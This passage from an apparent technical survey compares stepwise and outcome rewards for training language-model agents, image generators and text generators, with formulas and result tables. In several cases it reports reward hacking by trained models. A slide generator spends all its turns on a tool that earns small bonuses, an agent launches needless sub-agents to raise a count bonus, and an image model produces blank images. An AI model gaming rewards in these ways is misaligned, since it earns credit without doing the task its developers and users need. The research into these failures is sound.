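The process reward probably did this damage without dominating the advantages. Zhao and colleagues normalise the outcome and process terms separately, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ the process term has half the spread of the outcome term. If the two terms are uncorrelated, the process term accounts for $0.25/1.25$, or 20%, of the variance of the combined advantage.

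A term of that size can still steer the policy if it consistently pushes in one direction. The outcome term gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, so much of its effect on any one turn is noise that averages out. The process term depends on the turn itself and favours inspecting and checking on nearly every task. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the study doesn't measure the gradient from each reward.

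Stepwise rewards dominate more in *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, than in film editing. Most groups of attempts in *SpeechGym* fail completely, and in those groups only the rewards for individual tool calls can produce an update. Most of the film-editing scores give partial credit, so the outcome can vary between attempts even when none is fully right.

### Removing the process reward partway through

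The decayed run kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it according to

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \qquad \text{for } 20 < u < 30,$$

where $u$ is the number of the update. Because of the cube, most of the drop comes early: the weight is 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 onwards, the model trained on the outcome alone.

The decayed run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs are identical up to that point and afterwards differ only in the process weight and random sampling. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between runs that started separately. Over the last ten updates, the decayed run's outcome reward on training tasks averaged 0.394, higher than in either of the other runs.

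The process reward therefore seems to have helped during the first 20 updates and hurt when it stayed on. But its early benefit was uneven. Fine Cut accounts for nearly 90% of the decayed run's net gain over outcome-only training, and the decayed run scored slightly lower on Content Selection and Rough Cut.

Each row of the results comes from one training run. Zhao and colleagues tested every final model four times, which reduces the noise from sampling its answers but doesn't show how much another training run would differ. A gap such as 0.804 against 0.821 could easily be chance. The rise from 0.3% to 44.1% in attempts that hit a limit is much less likely to be chance. The researchers also chose the decay window after looking at the fixed-weight run's curves, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have picked it in advance.

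### Why the longest tasks gained most

On Fine Cut, the decayed run scored about 45% higher than the outcome-only run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward can't tell apart. To measure this, they had the process judge label the untrained model's turns as positive, neutral or negative, and computed

$$\text{mixing} = \frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-},$$

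where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative turns in an attempt. The result is 0 if all the labelled turns point the same way and 1 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.651 on Fine Cut and between 0.297 and 0.390 on the other task types. When a Fine Cut attempt turns out well, outcome-only training therefore reinforces many turns that the judge considers bad. A process reward can separate them.

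The turn counts suggest another reason. On Fine Cut, the untrained model already used 87.2 turns, and the fixed-weight model used 84.9. On the other three task types, the fixed weight raised the average from 15–22 turns to 70–85. Encouraging long attempts changed little on Fine Cut but brought the model much closer to its limits on the other tasks.

Fine Cut is also the only task type whose outcome score comes entirely from a judge model. The two judges are different Gemini models, and any biases they share could make the process reward look more useful on Fine Cut than it is. Four task types are too few to separate the effect of length from the effects of mixing and scoring method.

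### Harm can appear late

In the film-editing study, the outcome reward didn't start to fall until more than halfway through training, although the claim about early training suggests that damage would appear early. The delay is even clearer in *Seeing is Improving* (2026), which compares a complex process reward with a simple outcome reward for training a model to refine text layouts over several rounds. The final-answer scores of the two runs were nearly identical until step 250. After that, the process-reward run stalled and got worse, while the outcome-only run kept improving.

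At step 250 of those runs, the choice of reward appeared to make little difference. The later difference may still have originated in the early phase. The paper suggests that the process reward limited how well the model learned to produce a first draft, which later restricted how much it could improve by refining.

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, describe a more complete collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to produce slide presentations with 14 tools for searching, planning, writing and reviewing. Their reward for each action is

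$$r_{\text{step}} = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}},$$

where $Q$ is a quality score for the slides so far. It combines program checks with a language model's judgments of design and of how well the slides convey the original brief. The second term adds 0.01 for any successful action and 0.1 for successfully finalising the presentation, and subtracts 0.02 for a failed action.

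They then tested checkpoints from the longer of their two runs on 48 presentation briefs:

| Checkpoint | Quality | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.544 | 70.8% |
| Step 200 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| Step 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Step 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The training reward kept rising through the collapse. It averaged −0.66 over steps 150 to 199, −0.24 over steps 300 to 349 and about −0.1 after step 500. By step 1,000, the model used all 35 of its turns to call `review_deck`, a tool that reports on the presentation and always succeeds, even when there are no slides. Those calls earned $35 \times 0.01 = 0.35$ in bonuses. During training, the model lost two points for unreadable output and one for a failed call, so calling `review_deck` also avoided the penalties it risked by trying to write a slide.

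Kumar and Arunachalam describe the step reward as potential-based shaping, but that description fits only the change in quality. The 0.01 bonus isn't a difference between potentials, so nothing cancels it when the model repeats a call. Even so, repeating the call isn't the best policy under the formula. A presentation with a quality of 0.724 would earn 0.724 from the quality term alone, about twice what the reviews earned. The model moved towards the safe action even though a finished presentation would have earned a higher reward.

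Other settings probably contributed to the longer run's failure. Each update compared only two attempts per prompt, so the better one received an advantage of +1 and the other −1, even if their rewards differed by only 0.01. The run also had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The experiment included only two runs, on different amounts of data, and the shorter one stopped at step 200 with a quality of 0.689. Both runs used the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the longer one would have failed without it.

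A bonus can be exploited even when it rewards a checkable fact, such as a successful call. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent can hand sub-tasks to other agents it launches, and it earns a bonus when they succeed. Rewarding the number of successful sub-agents led the main agent to launch many on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks, and its success rate fell sharply after step 40. Training stayed stable when the bonus, with the same weight, rewarded the share of sub-agents that succeeded. Only the form of the bonus differed, so this comparison gives better evidence of cause than the slide-generation run.

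Late damage makes sense if a stepwise reward first encourages behaviour that the task needs. A film-editing model that rarely looks at the footage benefits from looking more. Once it has seen enough, the process reward still encourages it to keep looking, which uses up the turns it needs to finish. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar interpretation. On this account, the harm begins when the model has no useful ways left to earn stepwise reward, which may be long after the stepwise signal peaks. The process-only run of PURE, whose outcome score fell at update 270, also fits this pattern.

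### Training without the outcome term

An early collapse is also possible. Han, Wolfe and Howe (2026), in *TraversRL*, train a model to map pavements and crossings from aerial images. Starting from one point, the model repeatedly chooses a direction and a distance, adding one segment at a time to a network of paths. The outcome reward measures how closely the finished network overlaps with the true one. The step reward is the fraction of the newly covered area that lies on a real path:

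$$r_t = \frac{\Delta I_t}{\Delta A_t + \epsilon},$$

where $\Delta A_t$ is the area that the new segment adds, $\Delta I_t$ is the part of it that overlaps with the true network, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is a geometric calculation, with no judge involved.

Han and colleagues first tried replacing the outcome advantage with step rewards, normalised across attempts at each step number. The policy drifted rapidly from its starting point early in training and then collapsed. They attribute this to noise, because attempts explore the map in different orders. Step 12 might cross a road in one attempt and follow a straight pavement in another, so comparing the two steps' scores reveals little about which choice was better. Zhao and colleagues also compare turns with the same number, but they add the result to an outcome term.

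The version that worked kept the outcome advantage $A_i$ and normalised the step rewards within each attempt:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.1\,\tilde r_{i,t}, \qquad \tilde r_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards in attempt $i$. Apart from a cap on extreme values, the $\tilde r_{i,t}$ in each attempt add up to zero. The step rewards can therefore shift credit from one segment to another, but the average advantage of the attempt remains $A_i$, however many segments it has.

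Stopping always has a step reward of zero, so the step-reward term usually discourages it slightly. At a weight of 0.1, this did no visible harm. The networks had fewer branches than those trained on the outcome alone and, on average, preserved slightly more of the real connections.

The gains from adding step rewards were modest. On intersections in Washington State, the average overlap score for three versions of the model was 0.522 after supervised training, 0.549 with the outcome reward and 0.557 with both rewards. Across the three versions and three test areas, adding step rewards raised the overlap in seven of nine comparisons, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in one. The paper reports results over five random seeds, but these set the starting points for testing, not repeated training runs. It describes the collapse in a short note without a training curve, so it is better treated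 as a warning than as a measured result.

### Better outcomes with worse steps

Step quality can fall while outcomes improve, even when training doesn't reward individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* showed this in its DeepCoder-MT run, where the model has up to ten turns to write a program, see the test results and revise it. The step score is the share of unit tests that each submitted program passes, so it can be checked directly.

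The researchers measured step quality on a fixed set of 512 situations taken from the untrained model's attempts. At each checkpoint, they sampled eight next actions for every situation. Because the set is fixed, changes in the score come from the policy and not from easier or harder situations. But the curve therefore describes how the trained model acts in situations the untrained model tends to reach, which may differ from those the trained model reaches itself.

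A separate test of the trained model used equal numbers of situations from both models. In DeepCoder-MT, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of all situations, but in 67.3% of those where the previous step had gone wrong. In FrozenLake, a grid game where the researchers could calculate the exact value of every move, the figures were 42.8% overall and 65.7% after an error.

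Training seems to have made the model better at recovering from mistakes without making it better at avoiding them. Relying on recovery is a reasonable strategy when the model has ten turns and earns the same reward whether it succeeds on the second or the tenth, but it works less well when the model has few turns. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a DeepCoder-MT problem in at least one of eight attempts.

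| Training | A quarter of the turns | All ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| Outcome reward, fixed turn limit | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| Outcome reward, varied turn limit | 38.1% | 61.2% |

For the last row, the researchers used BudgetMix, which draws a random limit between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns for each group of attempts. Step quality then stayed steady or improved slightly as the outcome reward rose. Ordinary training used the same reward, so rewarding only the outcome doesn't inevitably cause the decline seen there. A generous turn limit seems to have contributed to it. The paper plots one curve for each method on each task, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction, which was the same on both tasks.

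The study also tested rewarding step quality directly. On FrozenLake, rewarding moves according to their exact values made performance more consistent across turn limits and helped most when the limits were tight. A strong language model used as a judge didn't provide reliably good step rewards across tasks, particularly on the more realistic tool-calling task.

### Runs where both rewards rise

The two kinds of reward can also rise together. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics and science problems that include images. Over one full run, the step and answer rewards both fluctuated from update to update, but their smoothed curves rose throughout.

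Several choices kept the step reward close to the final goal. The correct answer had twice the weight of correct steps, and supervised training on worked solutions came before reinforcement learning. The method also concentrates on decisive steps. To find them, it gives the model a worked solution up to each step in turn and samples 16 attempts to finish it. If seeing a step changes the share of correct answers from $q$ to $p$, the importance of that step is

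$$K = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

A step that raises the success rate from 20% to 60% scores 0.38, while one that raises it from 60% to 70% scores 0.02. Training focuses on the highest-scoring third of the steps in each solution, and the method repeats the search as the model improves. A large fall in the success rate also produces a high score, so the formula depends on sound worked solutions.

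The step reward is partly checkable because a program compares the model's steps with keywords from the reference solution. But another language model chose those keywords, and a valid step that takes a different route might not contain them.

Removing the step reward lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points on five benchmarks. However, the paper reports the same five scores for ordinary GRPO without the search for decisive steps. The comparison therefore seems to remove both the reward and the search, so it can't show how much the reward contributed by itself.

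*AgentLTL* (2026) trains tool-using agents to follow procedures, such as carrying out actions in a required order, and uses a program to check the record of each attempt. On held-out tasks, compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770, correct answers from 0.296 to 0.728, and similarity to a reference record from 0.301 to 0.782. Because all three rose, it is unlikely that the agents were gaming the rules with empty or nearly empty records, which could comply without solving anything. The results don't show that rewarding compliance helped the agents find correct answers, because that would require a run without the compliance reward.

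*Agent World Model* (2026) compares training with and without a step-level format reward. With the reward, agents quickly learned to make well-formed tool calls. Without it, more than 20% of their calls still had format errors after 50 updates, and the task completion rate levelled off below 40%, lower than with the reward. This matches the prediction from the ten-step task that an easy stepwise reward rises early and makes full success more common.

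Format doesn't always improve first. In SAW's tool-calling curves, correctness rose before format did. The early gain in *Agent World Model* also came without the growing number of turns that hurt the film-editing model. The format reward cut the average running time of an attempt by about 27%, which suggests that the agents weren't making extra calls to collect the reward.

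## Do denser rewards give better final results?

A faster start, such as the one the format reward gave in *Agent World Model*, matters most if it leads to a better finished model or a cheaper training run. Some experiments on final results keep the total reward the same and only deliver it earlier, so any difference comes from how training assigns credit. Others add a reward that measures something new, which can change the goal or add information that the outcome check lacks, so a gain from such a reward is weak evidence about the effect of timing.

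### From translation scores to rewards for every word

Text generators usually learn by predicting the next word of human-written text, a method called teacher forcing. This training doesn't teach them to continue from their own mistakes. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues instead trained networks on the score of a finished text, such as BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. A network that picks words at random almost never gets a useful score, so they started with next-word prediction and gradually switched to reinforcement learning. In 2016, Bahdanau and colleagues added a critic that estimates the value of each possible next word. They also rewarded each word by how much it changed the score of the partial text, which is a form of potential-based shaping.

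A few years later, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, used per-word rewards in a generative adversarial network. In this set-up, a generator writes sentences and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator judged only finished sentences, it would easily recognise every early attempt as fake, and the generator would have nothing to learn from. Their model, ScratchGAN, therefore receives a reward after each word,

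$$r_t = 2D_t - 1,$$

where $D_t$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text so far is real.

ScratchGAN matched ordinary next-word training on some measures of quality and diversity, though it was much worse at predicting real text. The dense reward's contribution is unclear because the researchers added their improvements one at a time to an older design that already rewarded every word. Of those improvements, larger batches helped most.

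Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, isolated the effect of timing. They first trained a language model, T5-Base, on paired examples. This teacher gives every possible next token $a$ a score $f(s,a)$ in context $s$, and they turned its scores into a reward for each token:

$$r_t = f(s_t, a_t) - \max_a f(s_{t+1}, a).$$

At the last token there is no next context, so the reward is just $f(s_T,a_T)$. Adding up the rewards and regrouping the terms gives

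$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = f(s_1,a_1) - \sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big[\max_a f(s_t,a) - f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

After the first token, the total reward consists of deductions, one for each token that the teacher scored below its highest-scoring option. The model could be trained with this reward on prompts that had no reference answers.

Hao and colleagues then gave the same total reward all at once, at the last token. They repeated the comparison with a different reward, which came from a model that predicts BLEU. The table gives BLEU-2 for dialogue and, for paraphrasing, a variant of BLEU that penalises copying the input.

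| Task | Reward | Before reinforcement learning | Paid at the end | Paid at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | From the teacher's scores | 8.96 | 9.75 | 11.02 |
| Dialogue | Predicted BLEU | 8.96 | 9.45 | 10.34 |
| Paraphrasing | From the teacher's scores | 23.27 | 23.63 | 23.78 |
| Paraphrasing | Predicted BLEU | 23.27 | 23.27 | 23.27 |

Stepwise rewards clearly helped on dialogue. On paraphrasing, they added 0.15 points with one reward and nothing with the other. Reduced noise is a likely reason for the gains. The algorithm that Hao and colleagues describe subtracts no baseline, and stepwise rewards let it credit each token with the reward-to-go instead of the whole return. In the ten-step task without a baseline, switching to the reward-to-go cut the variance by more than half.

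Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit in their toxicity experiment, where scoring each sentence led to faster learning and less toxic text than scoring the whole text once.

### What final scores reveal about the steps

With enough finished attempts, a learner may be able to estimate the value of each step from the final scores alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a version of this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Their learner is given a fixed collection of attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. Any method that needs stepwise rewards can then use these estimates.

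For $n$ attempts of $H$ steps, the estimated rewards misjudge a policy's expected return by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest factor by which the policy takes any action in any state more often than the policy that collected the data. Many standard methods that see every step reward also need an amount of data proportional to $C$. Losing the step labels therefore costs at most some power of $H$, whereas researchers had feared an exponential cost.

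This result is surprising because a function can overrate one step by a point, underrate the next by a point, and still get the total right. The proof relies on attempts that reach the same state by different routes. If the function overrates one route and underrates another, the steps that follow can't correct both errors, so some totals come out wrong. If the error is the same on every route to a state, later steps can cancel it, but they then cancel it for any new policy as well.

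Language models rarely get this benefit, because the state is usually all the text so far, and two different openings never lead to the same text. Suppose the outcome in the ten-step task is the number of right steps, and a policy with $p = 0.5$ collects the data. If the state is just the step number, a perfect policy takes the right action twice as often as the data-collecting policy, so $C = 2$. If the state is the whole history, the perfect sequence makes up one in 1,024 attempts, so $C = 1{,}024$. With twenty steps, $C$ is still 2 for the step number but exceeds a million for the history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states becomes coverage of whole sequences when a language model's actions are tokens.

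The theorem also doesn't make rare successes easier to find. If the outcome is one point for getting all ten steps right, the state must at least record whether a mistake has occurred, and $C$ is 1,024 again. Knowing when the point arrives wouldn't help, and giving partial credit would help only by changing the reward.

The theorem also assumes that the true step reward is among the candidate functions and that the data come from a fixed policy, which limits how far it applies to GRPO. Jia and colleagues leave training on a policy's own changing data to future work. Their result concerns how much information outcomes contain, so a particular algorithm may still use that information poorly.

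The same paper also examines which estimates can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Some PRMs predict how well a partial solution will turn out if a given policy $\mu$ finishes it. Rewarding each step with this predicted value can change the best policy, but rewarding it with the step's advantage under $\mu$ can't.

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes and then makes a second move. The easy route always gives a reward of 0.6. The hard route gives 1 after the right second move and 0 after the wrong one. The policy $\mu$ takes the easy route and would make the wrong second move on the hard route.

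| Route, with the best second move | True reward | Sum of predicted values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Hard | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4 |

The predicted values add up to more on the easy route because its 0.6 is counted twice. The advantages add up to 0.4 more on the hard route, which is exactly the difference in true reward. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy $\mu$ as rewards preserves the goal in this way. They also construct a task with a maximum return of 1 in which training on predicted values loses at least a third of a point.

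### The step credit already in GRPO

GRPO with only an outcome reward may already give some steps their own credit. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) start from rollouts in a group that begin with the same tokens. In one example, three of six rollouts share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each.

The group's mean is 0.42, and the three rollouts with the shared opening get advantages of +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11. The gradient for the shared tokens is the same in all three rollouts, so these advantages add up to −0.66. Scoring the opening by the average outcome of its three rollouts, 0.33, gives it an advantage of −0.22 in each rollout, which also adds up to −0.66. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of how good the opening is, meaning that it is based on random samples.

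The paper proves that outcome-only GRPO produces the same update as GRPO with these estimates as step rewards. The proof assumes that every token in the group has the same weight and that each batch is used for only one update, so clipping has no effect. Sullivan and Koller argue that because GRPO already assigns this hidden step credit, it may not need to be adapted to explicit step rewards.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems, and at least two rollouts shared an opening in 99.8% of groups of six. However, this count includes rollouts that share only their first token. The overlap grew sharply as accuracy levelled off, so it provided less step-level credit early in training, when the outcome signal tends to be weakest.

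The equivalence also only regroups terms already in the update, so it adds no information. If all six rollouts fail, every opening has an average reward of zero and the group still provides no learning signal. Once a rollout separates from the others, all its remaining tokens get the same credit. The theorem shows that an explicit step reward may partly duplicate what GRPO does, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from better estimates.

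In the six-rollout example, training makes the opening of the best rollout less likely because the two other rollouts with that opening failed. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a flaw and divide each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. They tested the change on a toy task in which GPT-2 turned left or right four times. The best path earned 1, the seven other paths with the same first turn earned −1, and the remaining eight earned 0.7. Late in training, GPT-2 took the best path 75% of the time with the modified method and never with ordinary GRPO.

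On mathematics benchmarks, the modified method scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. Ordinary GRPO gives more weight to openings that the policy uses often, which is the correct gradient if the aim is to raise the average reward. Dividing by the count gives rare openings extra influence, which seems to help exploration.

### What finer credit costs

GRPO gets its estimates for shared openings without extra computation. Sampling extra continuations from partial solutions can improve these estimates but takes more compute. Singh and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile in 1,668 runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fixed the main hypotheses and comparisons before running each experiment.

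Their Monte-Carlo reward cuts each solution at five points and samples $k$ continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. Each segment then gets credit for how much it changed this estimate. This credit is an estimated advantage, which is the form that preserves the goal in Jia and colleagues' theorem. The method adds it to GRPO's usual outcome advantage, which gives finer credit for the same final answer.

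With $k = 4$, every solution needs 20 continuations. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is about half as long as a full solution, so the continuations together use about ten times as many tokens as the solution itself. They should therefore account for about 91% of all tokens, which matches the measured share. Within a limit of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the Monte-Carlo reward made only 50.

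The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. After the same number of updates, the Monte-Carlo reward with $k = 4$ led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 percentage points. It trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens and by 7.8 points at equal training time. The gap is smaller at equal training time because the continuations are generated in large batches and never trained on, so they take less time per token.

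Using fewer continuations reduced the loss. The next table shows the difference from outcome-only GRPO in percentage points, based on twelve new runs per setting.

| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The equal-token result also held for three Qwen3 models, with losses of 8 to 10 points, and for easier word problems.

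These comparisons end early, when the Monte-Carlo runs have made few updates. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a longer test, with eight runs per method and solutions of up to 768 tokens. They trained four dense-reward methods for as long as outcome-only GRPO took to use its token budget. The reward with four continuations still finished 3.3 points behind GRPO. The reward with one continuation trailed by 1.1 points, a gap small enough to be chance. A version that took four optimisation steps on each batch also trailed by 1.1 points, and one that also trained on the continuations trailed by 5.2.

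The extra tokens needed for continuations are only part of the explanation, since step credit added little even without them. Singh and colleagues also tried a simple critic that predicts success from the model's internal activations and needs no extra tokens. Over 24 runs, crediting each segment with the change in predicted success left accuracy 0.4 points lower at equal tokens, a difference that could be chance. Using the prediction only as a baseline raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal time both versions had lower accuracy, by 1.2 and 0.7 points respectively.

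The same compute helped slightly more when it was used to choose prompts. A critic scored 24 candidate prompts for each update, and training mostly used those with a predicted success rate near 50%. With the same number of tokens, this improved Qwen3-0.6B by 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.8 points, but the other four models showed no significant gain with the same mix of problems. Outcome-only GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these results, so a poorly tuned baseline could easily make a dense reward look useful.

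VinePPO, an earlier method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, also samples continuations but gave the opposite result. As Singh and colleagues note, it outperformed GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It used nine continuations at every reasoning step, models already fine-tuned on the task, and a different update rule. The matched-compute result therefore applies most directly to small models writing short solutions with GRPO.

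### A correct direction with a bad result

In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the Monte-Carlo reward. They trained each run for 32 updates at a learning rate ten times higher than in the main study. They centred the step credit within each solution, normalised it and multiplied it by a weight $\alpha$ before adding it to the outcome advantage. Final accuracy was within three points of outcome-only training at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but 12.4 points lower at a weight of 5.

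The step credit still pointed in the right direction during these failed runs. The researchers estimated the gradient of expected accuracy from separate samples and compared it with the dense update, after removing from both any part that could have come from reweighting whole solutions. The cosine between the remaining parts, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, averaged 0.84 in tests of the reward's direction. In checkpoints from the high-weight runs, it stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

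Answer length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs, so the model wasn't padding its answers. Its choices became more random, with entropy rising from 0.21 to 0.58. It also drifted about 30 times as far from the starting model in KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the step reward.

A gradient guarantees improvement only for a small enough step, and training takes many larger ones. The test also leaves out the part of the update that compares whole solutions. If the outcome and step terms have the same spread before weighting and are uncorrelated, giving the step term a weight of 5 makes it 25/26, or 96%, of the variance in token credit. Adam then rescales the update as a whole, which could leave the outcome term with little effect. At a weight of 1, the step term would account for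 half the variance, and runs with that weight did about as well as outcome-only training. The experiment doesn't establish whether the outcome term's small share caused the collapse, but a reward can harm training even when it measures progress towards the right goal.

In another test, which also accounted for noise, the Monte-Carlo update was 1.56 times as efficient as the outcome-only update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token result correctly predicted that the Monte-Carlo reward would lose at equal tokens. However, the accuracies the researchers predicted from the test's scores were one to two points too high for every dense reward they checked. A designer can use such a test to rule out rewards that use too many tokens, but not to confirm a gain of a point or two.

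### Adding a reward that measures something new

Adding a new reward can improve the final result more than assigning finer credit for the same outcome, because the new reward can supply information that the outcome check lacks. Wu and colleagues found that, in question answering, three reward models for relevance, accuracy and completeness produced better answers than one overall preference score. The improvement can't be attributed to denser rewards alone, because the comparison also changed the number of dimensions and the human labels.

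Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied the mixture of process and outcome rewards more systematically in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward is one point for the right answer.

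| Process weight | Outcome weight | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |

The process reward alone beat the outcome reward by ten points, even on a test scored only by final answers. But the process reward appears to be a single number for each rollout, so the experiment compares partial credit with all-or-nothing credit. The process reward also uses information from the reference solutions that a final-answer check doesn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether delivering rewards at every step helps.

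The mixture with a process weight of 0.1 did worse than either reward alone, which Palandye and colleagues interpret as a sign of conflicting signals. With 1,319 test questions, a gap of 4.5 points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but it could come from differences between training runs, since the paper reports only one result for each mixture.

According to the paper's abstract, process-only training produces more valid reasoning and solution lengths closer to the references, but the paper's table shows the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model. The process-only solutions differed from the reference length by 6.49 steps, compared with 3.64 for the outcome-only solutions. The mixture with a process weight of 0.9 did best on both measures, with 60% of solutions valid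 and a length difference of 3.49 steps. A small outcome reward may have kept the reasoning valid, though 45 questions from one run per mixture are weak evidence.

*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced StepAgent, an earlier method for training tool-using agents. At each point in an expert's attempt, the agent proposes its own next action. A discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent earns more reward for actions that look like the expert's. The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B on four of the seven tasks.

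| Reward | Online shopping | Science experiments | Household tasks | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 65.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 35.2 |
| Step reward only | 67.6 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 37.8 |
| Both | 68.0 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 38.9 |

Across all seven tasks, training with the step reward alone scored 1.6 to 2.7 points higher than training with the final reward alone, and adding the final reward to the step reward raised scores by at most another 1.1 points. However, the paper reports identical scores for the final reward and for ETO, a separate method that learns from failed attempts, so the comparison seems to be between two different algorithms. Part of the gain may also come from the expert's example at every step, which a reward for the final result doesn't provide.

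### One confidence score for a whole image

Image generators can also receive a sequence-level reward built from measurements at several noise levels. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) describes a method called SOLACE. After the model generates an image, SOLACE adds known noise at several strengths and has the model predict that noise. Smaller errors count as greater confidence. SOLACE turns the error at each strength into a score and averages the scores into one reward for the image.

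With this reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on the GenEval benchmark rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and its accuracy at rendering text in images rose from 0.61 to 0.67. The main experiments use only the averaged reward, so they don't show whether separate rewards for each noise level would work better. Savani and colleagues compared stepwise and final rewards on the same image generator and found a modest advantage for stepwise gains, but they used a different kind of reward.

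SOLACE also helped repair a model trained on a different sequence-level reward, PickScore, which predicts human preferences. Training on PickScore had lowered the model's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54, and further training with SOLACE raised it to 0.77. The PickScore result fell from 23.50 to 22.73 but stayed above the original 22.34.

The number of denoising steps that received the reward also affected the results. Kim and Cho applied the update only to the last 60% of the steps. When they included more steps, the model learned to produce blank or textureless images, in which the added noise is easy to predict.

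## How can the sequence-level goal be kept in charge?

Kim and Cho kept SOLACE from producing blank images by limiting which denoising steps received its reward. Designers can also limit an easy reward by giving it only when the output is correct, lowering its weight as the policy learns it, or switching it off where it no longer applies. Or they can train separate policies on the easy and hard rewards.

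### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

A gate makes one reward conditional on another. Verma used a gate after simply adding the rewards failed for the search agent with five reward dimensions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response length only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

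The gate depends on how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one, a score $F$ between 0 and 1. If $b$ is the weighted total of the secondary rewards and penalties, the new reward is

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,b,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one. The table compares this with plain addition and with a strict gate that pays $b$ only for a fully right answer. Good formatting earns $b = 1.5$ and bad formatting earns nothing.

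| Rollout | Plain addition | Verma's gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well formatted | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half right, well formatted | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Right, badly formatted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, well formatted | 2.5 | 2.10 | 2.5 |

With plain addition, the well-formatted wrong answer outscores the badly formatted right one. Both gates reverse that order. Verma prefers the smooth gate because it still gives nearly correct answers some credit for good behaviour. But that credit also lets a well-formatted half-right answer outscore a badly formatted right one if $b$ can exceed about 1.6.

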